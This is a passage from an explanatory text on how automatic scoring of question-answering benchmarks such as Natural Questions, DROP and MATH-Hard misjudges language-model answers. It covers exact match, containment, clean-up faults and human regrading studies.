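By 2023 evaluators were also using NQ to score large language models, whose answers look even less like a marked stretch of Wikipedia. Kamalloo and colleagues, whose regrading of the TREC 2002 questions appeared above, worked mostly on NQ. They drew 301 of the 3,610 test questions at random and collected answers from 12 models. Ten of these search Wikipedia before answering. The other two are the versions of InstructGPT from the TREC regrading, and here the one given examples had 64 questions and answers from NQ's training data in its prompt.

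The 12 models produced 1,490 distinct answers. Two authors judged each one, seeing only the question and the answer, without knowing which model had written it or whether it was a reference answer. They could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), and a third annotator decided those. The team then added every accepted answer to the reference list for its question and scored the models again. No references were removed, so an answer that matched a wrong reference kept its credit. The new scores therefore correct for false rejection but not false acceptance.

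| Model | Exact match | Token F1 | Human accuracy | Share of its correct answers that exact match credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 | 18% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 45% |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 | 78% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 | 74% |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 | 73% |

Human regrading raised every model's score, by 24 points on average. When prompted with only the question, InstructGPT moved from a distant last place to a tie for fourth. When also given examples, it moved from eleventh to first, ahead of EMDR², which had the highest exact-match score among the systems that use search.

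Kendall's tau between the exact-match ranking and the human one was 0.23, and for token F1 it was 0.37. Pattern matching had reached 0.8 in the TREC years. The low figure for exact match comes mostly from InstructGPT. Exact match put 24 of the 66 pairs among the twelve models in the wrong order, and 17 of those 24 involve one of the two InstructGPT runs. For the ten searching systems alone, the published scores give a tau of about 0.64. Exact match gave a rough but usable ranking of systems of one type, and was unreliable once the ranking included a different type.

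Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 answers that the annotators had accepted and exact match had rejected.

| Cause | Share of the 493 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different wording | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Question with a long or open list of answers | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly, missing from the references |
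| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the US flag gained its 50th star |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | two dates for the next episode of the series *iZombie*, depending on when someone asks; "K'iche" listed as Mexico's largest ethnic group, where the answer is "Mestizos" |

Another class covers numbers that differ slightly, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees". Within the first row, the most common problem was an extra or missing word, as in "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" (11.4% of all the false rejections). The second most common was a sentence that contains the reference word for word, like "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995" (10.1%). Containment would accept these sentences and answers with an extra word at the beginning or end, but it would still reject a correct answer that contains none of the listed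 references.

### Why the winner changed

The ranking changed under human regrading mostly because exact match rejected a different share of each model's correct answers (last column of the table comparing InstructGPT with the searching systems). It credited about three in four of EMDR²'s correct answers, fewer than half of those from InstructGPT with examples, and fewer than one in five of those from InstructGPT without them.

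The retrieval systems had trained on NQ, so they had learned what its answers look like. Several also copied their answers from Wikipedia, where the annotators had marked the reference answers. InstructGPT could learn the expected form of an answer only from its prompt. Adding 64 examples to the prompt raised its exact-match score by 21.3 points but its accuracy under human grading by only 4.4, so the examples mostly taught it that form.

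After regrading, InstructGPT with examples led EMDR² by only 2.7 points, or eight questions out of 301, and another sample might have reversed their order. The more secure result is that EMDR²'s earlier 19-point lead disappeared.

Human marking of NQ can also be questionable. Kamalloo and colleagues cite InstructGPT's answer "Jack Nicholson" to the question of who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975 as fluent but false, because he won in 1976. But he received the award at the 1976 ceremony for a film released in 1975, and the Academy dates its awards by the year of the films. Many people would accept the answer, and an EfficientQA rater might well have called it possibly correct.

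Kamalloo and colleagues also tried three automatic graders that compare meaning: BEM, a small model trained to judge whether two answers are equivalent, and two LLM judges, InstructGPT and GPT-4. All three gave rankings much closer to the human one (tau of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.79), and GPT-4 cut the 493 false rejections to 137. But they had trouble with long answers. The annotators had marked 86 answers from InstructGPT without examples as wrong, and 47 of those contained claims that no source supports. As judges, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, BEM 18 and GPT-4 9. Grading with InstructGPT or BEM ranked InstructGPT without examples above InstructGPT with examples, the reverse of the human order.

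### Answers at another level of detail

Differences in level of detail caused 15% of the false rejections in this study and 14% of the definitely correct misses in EfficientQA. Adding the less specific answer to the reference list fixes the false rejection, but a vague answer then scores as much as a precise one, because every listed string counts equally. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives the example of a question asking where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters. The listed answers might be "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican". "London" is also true, but it would score zero unless the list included it.

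Their solution is to put the references in order, from the finest to the coarsest, and to report two scores. Accuracy gives credit for a match at any level. Informativeness gives less credit the further down the list the match comes. If the answer matches at level $i$, counting the finest as 1, its informativeness is

$$e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

and it is zero if nothing matches. The constant $\lambda$ sets how fast the credit falls. With $\lambda=0.5$, "The Barbican" earns 1, "London" earns 0.61 and "UK" earns 0.37.

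To build such lists, they took 12,452 questions about named things from an existing benchmark, looked up a short description of each entity in Wikidata, an open knowledge base, and had a language model write the coarser answers. For Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the answers are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" and "England". They checked 358 of the generated answers and found all were true, though some were uninformative or in the wrong order.

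Google's PaLM 2-L matched the original reference answer on 49.5% of the questions and matched only a less specific reference answer on another 5.6%. The gain is small because models tend to give a specific answer whether or not they can get it right. ChatGPT gave the economist Mark Bils's date of birth as "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958" on different attempts. A marker who requires the full date is right to fail all three, but the model seems to have learned the year.

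Yona and colleagues therefore sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what they had in common, which here is "1958". Counting coarser answers then raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. It is hard to say how much of that gain is knowledge because, as they note, a model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name but is much less likely to guess the right town. *Granuscore* (2026) found that the questions, the reference answers and the answers of six models consistently differed in level of detail on four benchmarks, so this kind of mismatch is not limited to NQ.

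### References that expire or were never right

A reference list can also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, picked out the questions in five benchmarks whose answers change over time, looked up the current answers with an automatic web search, and compared them with the stored ones. As of July 2025, 24.19% of the stored answers to NQ's time-sensitive questions no longer agreed with the search. The figure was 37.05% for TriviaQA and 63.78% for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The outdated share of each whole benchmark is smaller. The search was right in about 90% of the cases that people checked, so some of the apparent ageing must come from its mistakes.

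How much outdated reference answers lower a model's score depends on how current the model's own answers are. Jiang and colleagues counted how often a model gave the up-to-date answer and was marked wrong because the reference was old. On NQ's time-sensitive questions, this happened to Meta's Llama-3-8B 10.28% of the time and to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 24.06% of the time. The second figure looks too high, because it would mean that GPT-4o mini gave the current answer to practically every question with an expired reference. GPT-4o mini also helped to extract the "current" answers from the search results, so its own answers may have matched them for reasons other than being right.

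Some reference answers were wrong from the start, like the K'iche answer in NQ. Newer benchmarks check for such errors, which gives an idea of how common they are. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 hard factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, includes a question only if two people independently gave the same answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a third person then answered 1,000 of the questions and disagreed on 5.6%. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, attributed half of them to errors by the third person or the grader, and estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty.

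Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found a higher share of problem questions in SimpleQA than OpenAI's 3% when they built a cleaner version, *SimpleQA Verified*. They regard NQ and TriviaQA as saturated, meaning that current models do too well on them for the scores to separate the best from the rest. After removing near-duplicates from SimpleQA and balancing the topics, they had 1,218 questions left. They then compared the sources for each answer and removed 145 of them (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. Their selection method probably explains part of the difference from OpenAI's figure. When choosing between similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong, which would favor questions with faulty reference answers because correct answers to those are marked wrong.

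Removing those questions raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0 to 56.5. (SimpleQA calls this score F1, but it has nothing to do with words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and an LLM judge does the marking.)

Haas and colleagues then rewrote the numeric references to include a range, with no leeway for small counts, about 1% for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. Gemini's score on the same 1,073 questions rose again, to 58.4. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. The new instructions accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so a model's answer of 8,333, which had been wrong under the old instructions, became correct.

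## The DROP benchmark on the Open LLM Leaderboard: a fault in the clean-up step

On Natural Questions, most of the correct answers that exact match rejected were worded differently from the references. On DROP, a reading benchmark, a model could write the exact reference answer and still score zero, because of the program that cleaned the text and the rule for when the model should stop writing.

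The Open LLM Leaderboard was Hugging Face's public ranking of models that anyone can download. In 2023 the company added three benchmarks to it, including DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs), and ran them with the LM Evaluation Harness, a testing program from the research group EleutherAI. Three weeks later it reported in *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive* that the overwhelming majority of models had scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP. It had expected DROP scores to rise with a model's average on the four original benchmarks, but this held for only a few models.

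### How DROP scores numbers

DROP has about 96,000 questions about paragraphs of text, and many need counting, sorting or arithmetic. One example, from the *DROP* page of Inspect Evals (a collection of ready-made tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute), gives a summary of an American football game and asks how long the longest scoring play in the first quarter was. The answer is 49 yards, because the quarter had an 11-yard touchdown and a 49-yard field goal. According to *NT5?!* (2021), a study of numerical reasoning, about 61% of the questions are number questions like this.

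The benchmark's original paper, *DROP* (2019), uses SQuAD's exact match and makes one change to its token F1. If the numbers in the response and the reference don't match, F1 is zero, however many other words they share. The response "12 yards" scores 0.5 against the reference "10 yards" under SQuAD's rule, and zero under DROP's. This is sensible for a test of arithmetic, but a response also scores zero if the scoring program misreads its number.

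DROP's clean-up, unlike SQuAD's, converts anything it can read as a number to decimal form, so that "10" and "10.0" count as the same number.

### How the clean-up lost the answer

In Hugging Face's example, the reference answer was "10". The model wrote "10", two line breaks, and then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". The table shows the reference and the start of the response at each stage of the clean-up, with ↵ for a line break.

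| Step | Reference | Start of the response |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text at spaces and hyphens | 10 | 10↵↵Passage: |
| Delete punctuation | 10 | 10↵↵Passage |
| Rewrite numbers as decimals | 10.0 | 10↵↵Passage |
| Remove articles, tidy the white space | 10.0 | 10 passage |

The program doesn't split text at line breaks, so it treated "10↵↵Passage:" as a single piece, which it couldn't read as a number. It replaced the line breaks with a space only after the number step. The cleaned response was "10 passage 2011.0 census recorded population of 1001360.0", which has no word in common with the correct answer, "10.0", so its F1 was zero.

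The same thing happens whenever white space other than an ordinary space comes straight after a number. Repairing this step alone would not have raised the response's score much. The response has eight words after clean-up and the reference has one, so even with a match on "10.0" its F1 would have been $2/(8+1)=0.22$.

AllenNLP, the software library that documents the official DROP scorer, describes a prediction as the answer string itself or a list of such strings. The reading systems of 2019 could supply that, but a language model continues a prompt with running text, so an extra step has to identify where the answer ends.

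### A full stop as the end marker

The harness ended each response at the first full stop, which works if a model answers in one sentence. But the prompt contained several worked examples, each with a passage, a question and an answer, and better models tended to continue the pattern. After answering, they began inventing another passage, and the harness cut them off only at the end of its first sentence. This is why the response above ends after "1,001,360".

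Hugging Face and the team behind Zeno, a tool for exploring evaluation results, studied the responses of five models. Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B had scored lower on DROP than expected, Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B had done as well on DROP as on other benchmarks, and XGLM-7.5B was in between. The Zeno team found that no model had got any decimal answers right, and that good models that wrote long responses had lower F1 scores.

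Hugging Face concluded that the full stop had caused both problems. A model about to write "12.25" stopped at "12", because a decimal point is the same character as a full stop, and it then scored zero under DROP's number rule. A good model that followed the format of the examples wrote a correct answer and then a sentence of an invented passage, and every extra word lowered its F1. The post doesn't explain how Yi-34B and Tigerbot-70B avoided this.

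Ending responses at the first line break would solve both problems. Hugging Face tested this without running the models again, by cutting the stored responses at their first line break and scoring what remained. The new DROP scores correlated with the models' scores on the other benchmarks, as the company had originally expected. This is good evidence for the diagnosis, although it doesn't show that each answer was scored correctly. The cut also couldn't restore digits missing after a decimal point, because the models had never written them.

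Hugging Face would have had to run the models again to recover those answers. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the response began correctly but stopped at the decimal point. In 40% of the remaining cases, the response ended in a number that the full stop might have cut short. Together these make up 46% of all cases, and Hugging Face put the total above 50% after allowing for responses that the clean-up had spoiled.

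That total is probably too high, because a response can end in a number at a full stop and still be complete, as in the example above. The company could also have rescored the responses that only the clean-up had spoiled, without running any model. But even a partial rerun would have taken a lot of GPU time, since the last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of it, much of it for DROP.

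The EleutherAI team helped with the investigation, which showed that the harness already followed the official DROP code very strictly. The benchmark therefore needed a new scoring program, and Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote one.

### Regrading the mathematics test in 2025

The leaderboard had a similar problem with MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult school and university problems. The prompt contained five worked examples, and the model had to finish with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The program took the answer from that text, converted it into a mathematical expression with the algebra library SymPy, and compared it with the reference.

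Any of these three steps could fail. The table gives cases from Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), which introduced a new checker to the leaderboard.

| Step | Model's answer | Old program | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars" | found nothing | 5 |
| Find the answer | "So it's 1/9" | found nothing | 1/9 |
| Convert it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | the whole equation |
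| Convert it | 100% | found nothing | 1 |
| Compare it | 0.333333, with reference 1/3 | different | equal |
| Compare it | k = 1, with reference 1 | different | equal |

Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models ever submitted to the leaderboard. The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points. DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores, because they usually put the final answer inside the typesetting command `\boxed`, and the old program couldn't extract it from there. Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled their scores. In algebra and prealgebra, where answers are often sets or matrices, some models gained nearly 90 points. The top 20 on the mathematics test changed completely, and some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although its top four stayed the same.

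The old score therefore measured both whether a model could solve the problem and whether it would copy a particular closing sentence. Testing the second is fair if the aim is to measure how well models follow instructions, but people read MATH-Hard as a measure of mathematical ability.

Hugging Face doesn't report a human check of the newly accepted answers, so some of the gain could come from accepting wrong answers, though other evidence suggests that this part is small. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic graders, reports that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accept are correct, although these checkers accept on average only 86% to 93% of correct answers. However, the review mentions one checker that wrongly accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. Any program that allows for rounding carries this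 kind of risk.

Hugging Face wrote that Math-Verify had completely fixed these issues, but later tests show that rule-based checkers of this kind still reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found false rejections when it tested several checkers, including Hugging Face's. Results are much worse outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, in subjects including physics, engineering and economics, and a checker built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them. These were not human judgments, but Gemini's mistakes alone can hardly explain so large a gap. False rejections were most common when the answer was a list or text, but they also happened in multiple choice, such as when a model described its choice in words instead of giving the letter.

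### Which part of the score belongs to the model

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, describe a score as the result of a chain of steps. In slightly simplified form, for a model $m$ and a set of questions $D$, it is

$$\text{score}(m)=\text{Aggregate}\Big(\text{Extract and mark}\big(\text{Generate}(m,\ \text{Prompt}(D))\big)\Big)$$

The model is used only in the generation step, whose output also depends on settings such as the end marker and the maximum length. An evaluator can measure another step's effect on the score by changing only that step. For example, if the evaluator applies a new extraction rule to the same stored responses, any difference in the score comes from the rule.

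Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B once on 1,319 school-level word problems from the benchmark GSM8K and scored the same responses with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the response gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after the benchmark's own answer marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. A reader who saw only the lowest score would have underestimated the model's accuracy by more than 35 points.

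Verma also kept the marking fixed and changed the maximum length of a response:

| Maximum length in tokens | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Accuracy measures a model's arithmetic only when nearly all its responses can finish, so the share of responses cut off at the length limit is worth reporting with any score. For DROP, that share would not have exposed the fault, because the responses ended at a full stop. The useful clue was that all the models failed on every decimal answer, which is hard to explain by a lack of ability when the models differed so much in quality.

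Effects this large are not typical. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, which covered ten models and eight cybersecurity benchmarks, changing the extractor moved scores by up to 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was only 1.3. The mathematics regrading also produced a modest average gain and a few enormous ones. A scoring program can be nearly harmless for most models and still ruin the score of one that writes its answers in a way the program wasn't designed to handle.

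In the DROP example, the model got the "10" from reading the passage. It also tended to go on and invent another passage, but that has little to do with reading, and a different end marker would have hidden it. The clean-up step alone caused the zero. The published score combined all three effects, so readers couldn't use it to judge how well the model understood paragraphs.

The number of questions processed at once, called the batch size, may also affect the score. In a forum thread titled *drop score unreproducable in local server*, a user reported that a model's F1 on DROP was 0.206 with a batch size of two and 0.146 with a batch size of eight. Hugging Face replied that it always used a batch size of one and had already found DROP's scores unreliable.

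### Whether DROP's scoring has been repaired

Evaluators have mostly worked around the fault, but the official scoring code still marks down some correct answers. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, ran the code on 12 pairs of answers. Each pair had an answer that received full marks and the same answer with a different spelling or date order. The changes lowered exact match from 100% to 33.3% and F1 from 100% to 77.2%. The six spelling changes lowered F1 by 45.7 points on average, while the date changes didn't affect it because F1 ignores word order. Twelve pairs are too few to estimate how often this happens in practice, and the test didn't include line breaks after a number.

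The usual workaround is to have the model label its final answer. EvalScope's *DROP* set-up, for example, asks the model to reason step by step and then write a last line beginning "Answer:". A program that scores only the rest of that line gets a bare answer, as the official code expects, with no invented passage after the number. But a model that leaves out the line may lose the mark, which is the same dependence on format that hurt DeepSeek on the mathematics test. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), LFM2's developers wrote their own evaluation programs because open-source parsers can miss correct answers over differences in formatting.

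Ending responses at a line break is no longer a safe general rule, although it fixed the 2023 scores. Berriche and colleagues found the rule in RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where it cut off Qwen3.6 during its reasoning, before the model had written an answer. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before extracting the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points.

Scores on DROP are now far above those of 2023. In OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a published set of test programs and results, F1 ranges from 59.5 for Llama 3.1 8B to 90.2 for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI regards the benchmark as saturated for its newer models, and it stopped adding results for new models in July 2025. GPT-4.1 scored 79.4, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 81.0 and the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, 82.2. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same three models ranked in the opposite order, with 90.2,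 87.5 and 80.1. The smallest model is unlikely to be the best reader. Part of the difference between these DROP scores probably comes from how closely each model's wording fits the reference answers, which is a reason not to read much into small differences near the top.

The Open LLM Leaderboard itself has closed, and DROP never returned to it.

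## Full-sentence answers: the move from exact match to containment

Models on the Open LLM Leaderboard scored lower on DROP because of text they wrote after the answer. Chat models put the answer inside a sentence, because developers train them to reply the way a helpful person would, and cleaning up the text can't make a full sentence match a two-word reference. With Wikipedia passages in its prompt, the chat version of Meta's Llama-2 scored 0.64% on Natural Questions by exact match, but 59.28% by token recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response.

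Both figures come from Adlakha and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*. They hired people to mark a sample of responses, then checked which automatic score came closest to the human marks.

### Human marks for 1,200 responses

Besides Llama-2, they tested Google's Flan-T5, Stanford's Alpaca and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The questions came from three benchmarks: NQ, HotpotQA and TopiOCQA. HotpotQA questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and TopiOCQA questions follow on from each other in a conversation. Reference answers average about two words in NQ and HotpotQA and eleven in TopiOCQA. Each prompt included the question and four or eight passages found by a search program.

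For each model and benchmark, the team drew 100 responses to questions where the search had found the right passage, so that any errors came from the model rather than the search program. Two graduate students marked each response. They disagreed on about 8% of the responses, and a third mark settled those cases. The students accepted 961 of the 1,200 responses and rejected 239.

Exact match gave credit to 22% of the 961 correct responses and to one of the 239 wrong ones. Token F1 did only slightly better. With a threshold of 0.5, it credited 39% of the correct responses. (The paper also gives 39% as the share that F1 rejected, but the median correct response scored 0.33, so most of them must have failed.)

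The team then categorized the correct responses that had an F1 of 0.3 or less. In 60.81% of these cases, the response contained more than the reference. One question asked which theater has the composer of the musical *Big Fish* as a resident artist, and the reference answer was "Ars Nova Theater". Alpaca named the composer and then the theater in a sentence that has 20 words after clean-up, so its F1 was $2\cdot 3/(20+3)=0.26$.

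Another 10.81% were answers to open-ended questions, like "what was the watergate scandal?". The reference mentions "clandestine and often illegal activities" by members of Nixon's administration, while Flan-T5 described a political scandal that led to Nixon's resignation. After clean-up, its response contains only four of the reference's 15 words ("was", "of", "Nixon" and "administration"), so even its token recall is 0.27.

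Adlakha and colleagues compared each automatic score with the human marks using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the responses identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Score | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.27 |
| Token precision | 0.44 |
| Token F1 | 0.47 |
| Containment | 0.53 |
| BEM | 0.54 |
| Token recall | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.61 |
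| GPT-4 as judge | 0.67 |

Token recall did best among the scores that only compare words. Containment is stricter because it requires all the reference's words to appear together and in order. The response "John F. Kennedy" has both words of the reference "John Kennedy", so its recall is 1, but it doesn't contain that string. An eleven-word reference from TopiOCQA will rarely appear word for word in a response.

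Recall also gives wrong responses more credit, with an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.10 for F1 and 0.13 for the GPT-4 judge. The team still used recall to score the full benchmarks, because GPT-4 was too expensive for that many responses and its reliability as a judge was unclear.

The table shows the results on NQ. FiD is a much smaller model that had trained on the benchmark.

| Model | Token recall | Token F1 | Exact match |
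|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 59.28 | 9.78 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.98 | 16.22 | 1.41 |
| FiD | 54.45 | 53.93 | 46.57 |
| Flan-T5 | 54.03 | 50.62 | 41.16 |
| Alpaca | 48.82 | 19.50 | 8.84 |

FiD beat GPT-3.5 by 45 points on exact match but trailed it by 3.5 points on recall. Nearly all of the 45-point gap came from answer format. GPT-3.5's small lead on recall is weak evidence that it was better than FiD, since the students marked none of FiD's responses and a long wrong response has more chances to include a word from the reference. Flan-T5 kept a high exact-match score because its training data included NQ, with the short answers the benchmark expects.

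The scoring rule can also reverse a conclusion about training. Yuan and colleagues compared the original LLaMA-7B with Vicuna-7B, a version trained further on conversations. With only the question in the prompt, Vicuna led by 24.65 to 14.65 on exact match, but LLaMA led by 35.20 to 33.25 on containment. The conversational training therefore appears to improve factual recall under exact match but slightly harm it under containment. Yuan and colleagues concluded that it did harm, because the original models also led when the prompt included examples of short answers.

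### K-precision: checking the rest of the response

Unlike token F1, recall doesn't penalise extra words. If a model answered "Judi Dench was born in York, a Welsh city" and the reference was "York", its recall would be 1, the same as for "York" alone, although York is in England. A response that listed every city in Britain would also have a recall of 1.

Adlakha and colleagues therefore added a second score for models that answer from a supplied passage. K-precision (the K stands for knowledge) is the share of the response's words that appear in the passage $K$:

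$$\text{K-precision}(r,K)=\frac{\text{number of words in } r \text{ that appear in } K}{|r|}$$

If the passage says "Judi Dench was born in York in 1934", it contains six of the response's eight words after clean-up, so the response's K-precision is 0.75. The score would be the same if the response had called York an English city. K-precision measures whether the passage supports the response, not whether the response is true. When GPT-3.5 answered a question about where the band One Direction comes from, it correctly added Mullingar, one member's Irish home town, but the passage didn't mention it.

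To test the score, the students judged whether the passage fully supported each of 544 responses. K-precision correlated with their judgments at 0.50, close to GPT-4's 0.55 and well above GPT-3.5's 0.24. An older score, the F1 between response and passage, correlated at −0.10. The F1 score penalises a response for leaving out parts of the passage, which any short answer has to do.

On this measure the models ranked in a different order. Given the right passage for each NQ question, Flan-T5 had a K-precision of 94.0, Llama-2 69.4 and GPT-3.5 65.5. Some of this gap comes from style, because a phrase copied from the passage scores 100 and a reworded sentence loses points for ordinary words that aren't in the passage.

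K-precision is weak at catching small changes. In one case the passage gave a dragonfly's average cruising speed as 9.9 mph, and GPT-3.5 wrote 10 to 15 mph. The students marked the response as only partly supported, but a changed number barely lowers K-precision because it affects only one or two words out of dozens.

A model can also get full K-precision and full recall by copying out the whole passage, as long as the passage contains the answer. Adlakha and colleagues recommend a third test, in which the model gets an irrelevant passage and should say that it doesn't know. GPT-3.5 did so on 98.4% of NQ questions, but it also declined to answer 47.4% of the time when given the right passage.

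Benchmarks that ask a model to answer from memory provide no passage, so they can't use K-precision. Most evaluators score these answers by containment or with an LLM judge.

### One-way and two-way containment

One-way containment searches the response for a reference answer. Two-way containment also searches each reference for the response:

$$\text{Two-way}(r,A)=\max_{a\in A}\ \mathbf{1}[\,N(a)\text{ appears in }N(r)\ \text{ or }\ N(r)\text{ appears in }N(a)\,]$$

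The second check gives credit to answers that are shorter than the reference, such as "Kennedy" for "John F. Kennedy", but it also accepts "John". If the program compares characters rather than whole words, it accepts "no" for "Norway". Long aliases on the reference list make these errors more likely, because a short wrong answer can match part of any of them.

*Beyond Math and Code*, cited in the first section, used two-way containment to evaluate CorVer, a training method that rewards a model for sentences linking names that often occur together in Wikipedia. The team compared the original Llama-3.2-3B with versions trained by CorVer and by a rival method, FSPO. They then rescored all the answers to 35,821 questions with one-way containment and had an LLM judge grade 900 answers by meaning, 300 from each model.

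| Version | Answers accepted only by the reverse check | Two-way, all questions | One-way, all questions | Two-way, 300 questions | LLM judge, same 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 457 | 37.68 | 36.20 | 42.00 | 44.00 |
| FSPO | 432 | 40.60 | 39.36 | 47.00 | 47.33 |
| CorVer | 132 | 45.98 | 45.67 | 52.33 | 54.33 |

CorVer's lead over FSPO grew from 5.38 points to 6.31 without the reverse check, probably because CorVer's model gives longer answers, which can't fit inside a reference. Longer answers can also include the reference by chance, so the wider lead doesn't necessarily mean that the model is more accurate. The judge's marks are better evidence and put CorVer 7 points ahead of FSPO, although no person checked the judge.

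### Whole words or characters

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tested whether one small language model could pass its internal state directly to another. They scored the same responses by characters and by whole words. Exact match was zero in every condition because the models rarely wrote only the short answer.

When the receiving model answered 396 questions on its own, character matching accepted 41 answers and whole-word matching accepted 35. In the other six, the reference appeared only inside a longer word. When Zhang and Xin replaced the model's internal state with the translated one, its answers became almost useless. Character matching then accepted four on average and whole-word matching accepted one. A few accidental matches make little difference to a strong model's score but can make up most of a weak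 model's score.

Whole-word matching still allows some accidental matches. If the aliases for "United States" include "US", a program that lowercases all text will find a match in "He told us it was France".

### Finding the answer in a long response

Containment is more reliable if the program searches only the final answer. Many models now write out their reasoning first, and that reasoning may mention the reference answer even if the model goes on to give a different one. *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory in models that handle both images and text, gives this as a reason substring matching inflates scores, and uses an LLM judge as its main measure.

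The usual fix is to tell the model to mark its answer. *Beyond Math and Code* asks for the final answer between a pair of tags and scores only the text between them. *Rank4Gen* (2026), a study of how to choose passages for a model to read, asks for a line beginning "Answer:" and takes the text after the last such label. If a model revises its answer under a second label, this rule scores the revised answer.

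Without a label, the program has to guess where the answer ends. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cuts the response at the first line break, or at the first full stop that follows three lower-case letters and precedes a space and a capital. The rule avoids the problem with decimals on DROP and doesn't stop at "Dr. Smith" or "J. K. Rowling", but it cuts the answer off after "Prof." in "Prof. Higgs". It also misses the end of a sentence that finishes with a year, so the search continues into the next sentence.

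Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, describe a pipeline that combines several of these fixes:

1. Take the first non-empty line after an opening such as "Answer:" or "The answer is".
2. Remove stock phrases such as "Sure, the answer is" and "Based on the provided information".
3. Remove quotation marks and brackets from the ends, along with articles and final full stops.
4. Accept the answer if it matches any alias in Wikidata as a whole word or phrase. The aliases include abbreviations, translations and spellings in other scripts.

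Removing stock phrases matters a lot for exact match and token F1 but hardly at all for one-way containment, which ignores whatever surrounds the answer. It does matter for two-way containment, because "Sure, the answer is Kennedy" fits inside "John F. Kennedy" only after "Sure, the answer is" has been removed.

Two annotators checked 500 answers that the pipeline had marked wrong and found that 493 were indeed wrong. Of the other seven, three gave a different level of detail, such as "Woodstock" instead of "Blenheim Palace" for Churchill's birthplace. Two were aliases missing from the answer list, including "Khalil Gibran" for "Kahlil Gibran", and two were marked wrong because of extraction errors.

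That is a far lower rate of false rejection than in EfficientQA, where raters judged 13% of the answers that exact match had rejected to be definitely correct. The samples differ, though, because Huang and colleagues were studying confident errors and drew only answers to which the model had given a probability of at least 95%. They also didn't check the answers that the pipeline had accepted, where a long list of aliases is most likely to cause mistakes. Regrading studies from 2026, which a later section covers, measure both false rejections and false acceptances.

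### Clean-up in other languages

SQuAD's clean-up relies on words keeping the same form from one sentence to the next and on spaces separating them. Turkish words change form because Turkish adds endings where English uses separate words. "In Ankara" is "Ankara'da", which becomes "ankarada" once the program lowercases it and deletes the apostrophe. Whole-word matching then fails to find "ankara". Character matching finds it, but fails when an ending changes the word itself. For example, "çelik" (steel) can become "çeliği" when it is the object of a sentence.

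Even lower-casing can go wrong. Turkish has a dotted and a dotless i, and the capital dotless i looks like the English I. A program that lower-cases by English rules turns "IŞIK" ("light") into "işik", which doesn't match the correct form, "ışık".

Numbers and dates also cause trouble. Turkish uses a comma as the decimal point, so twelve and a half is "12,5". SQuAD's clean-up deletes the comma, turning the number into "125". The same thing happens to "12.5" in English. "29 Ekim 1923" and "29.10.1923" are the same date, but the clean-up turns them into "29 ekim 1923" and "29101923", which don't match.

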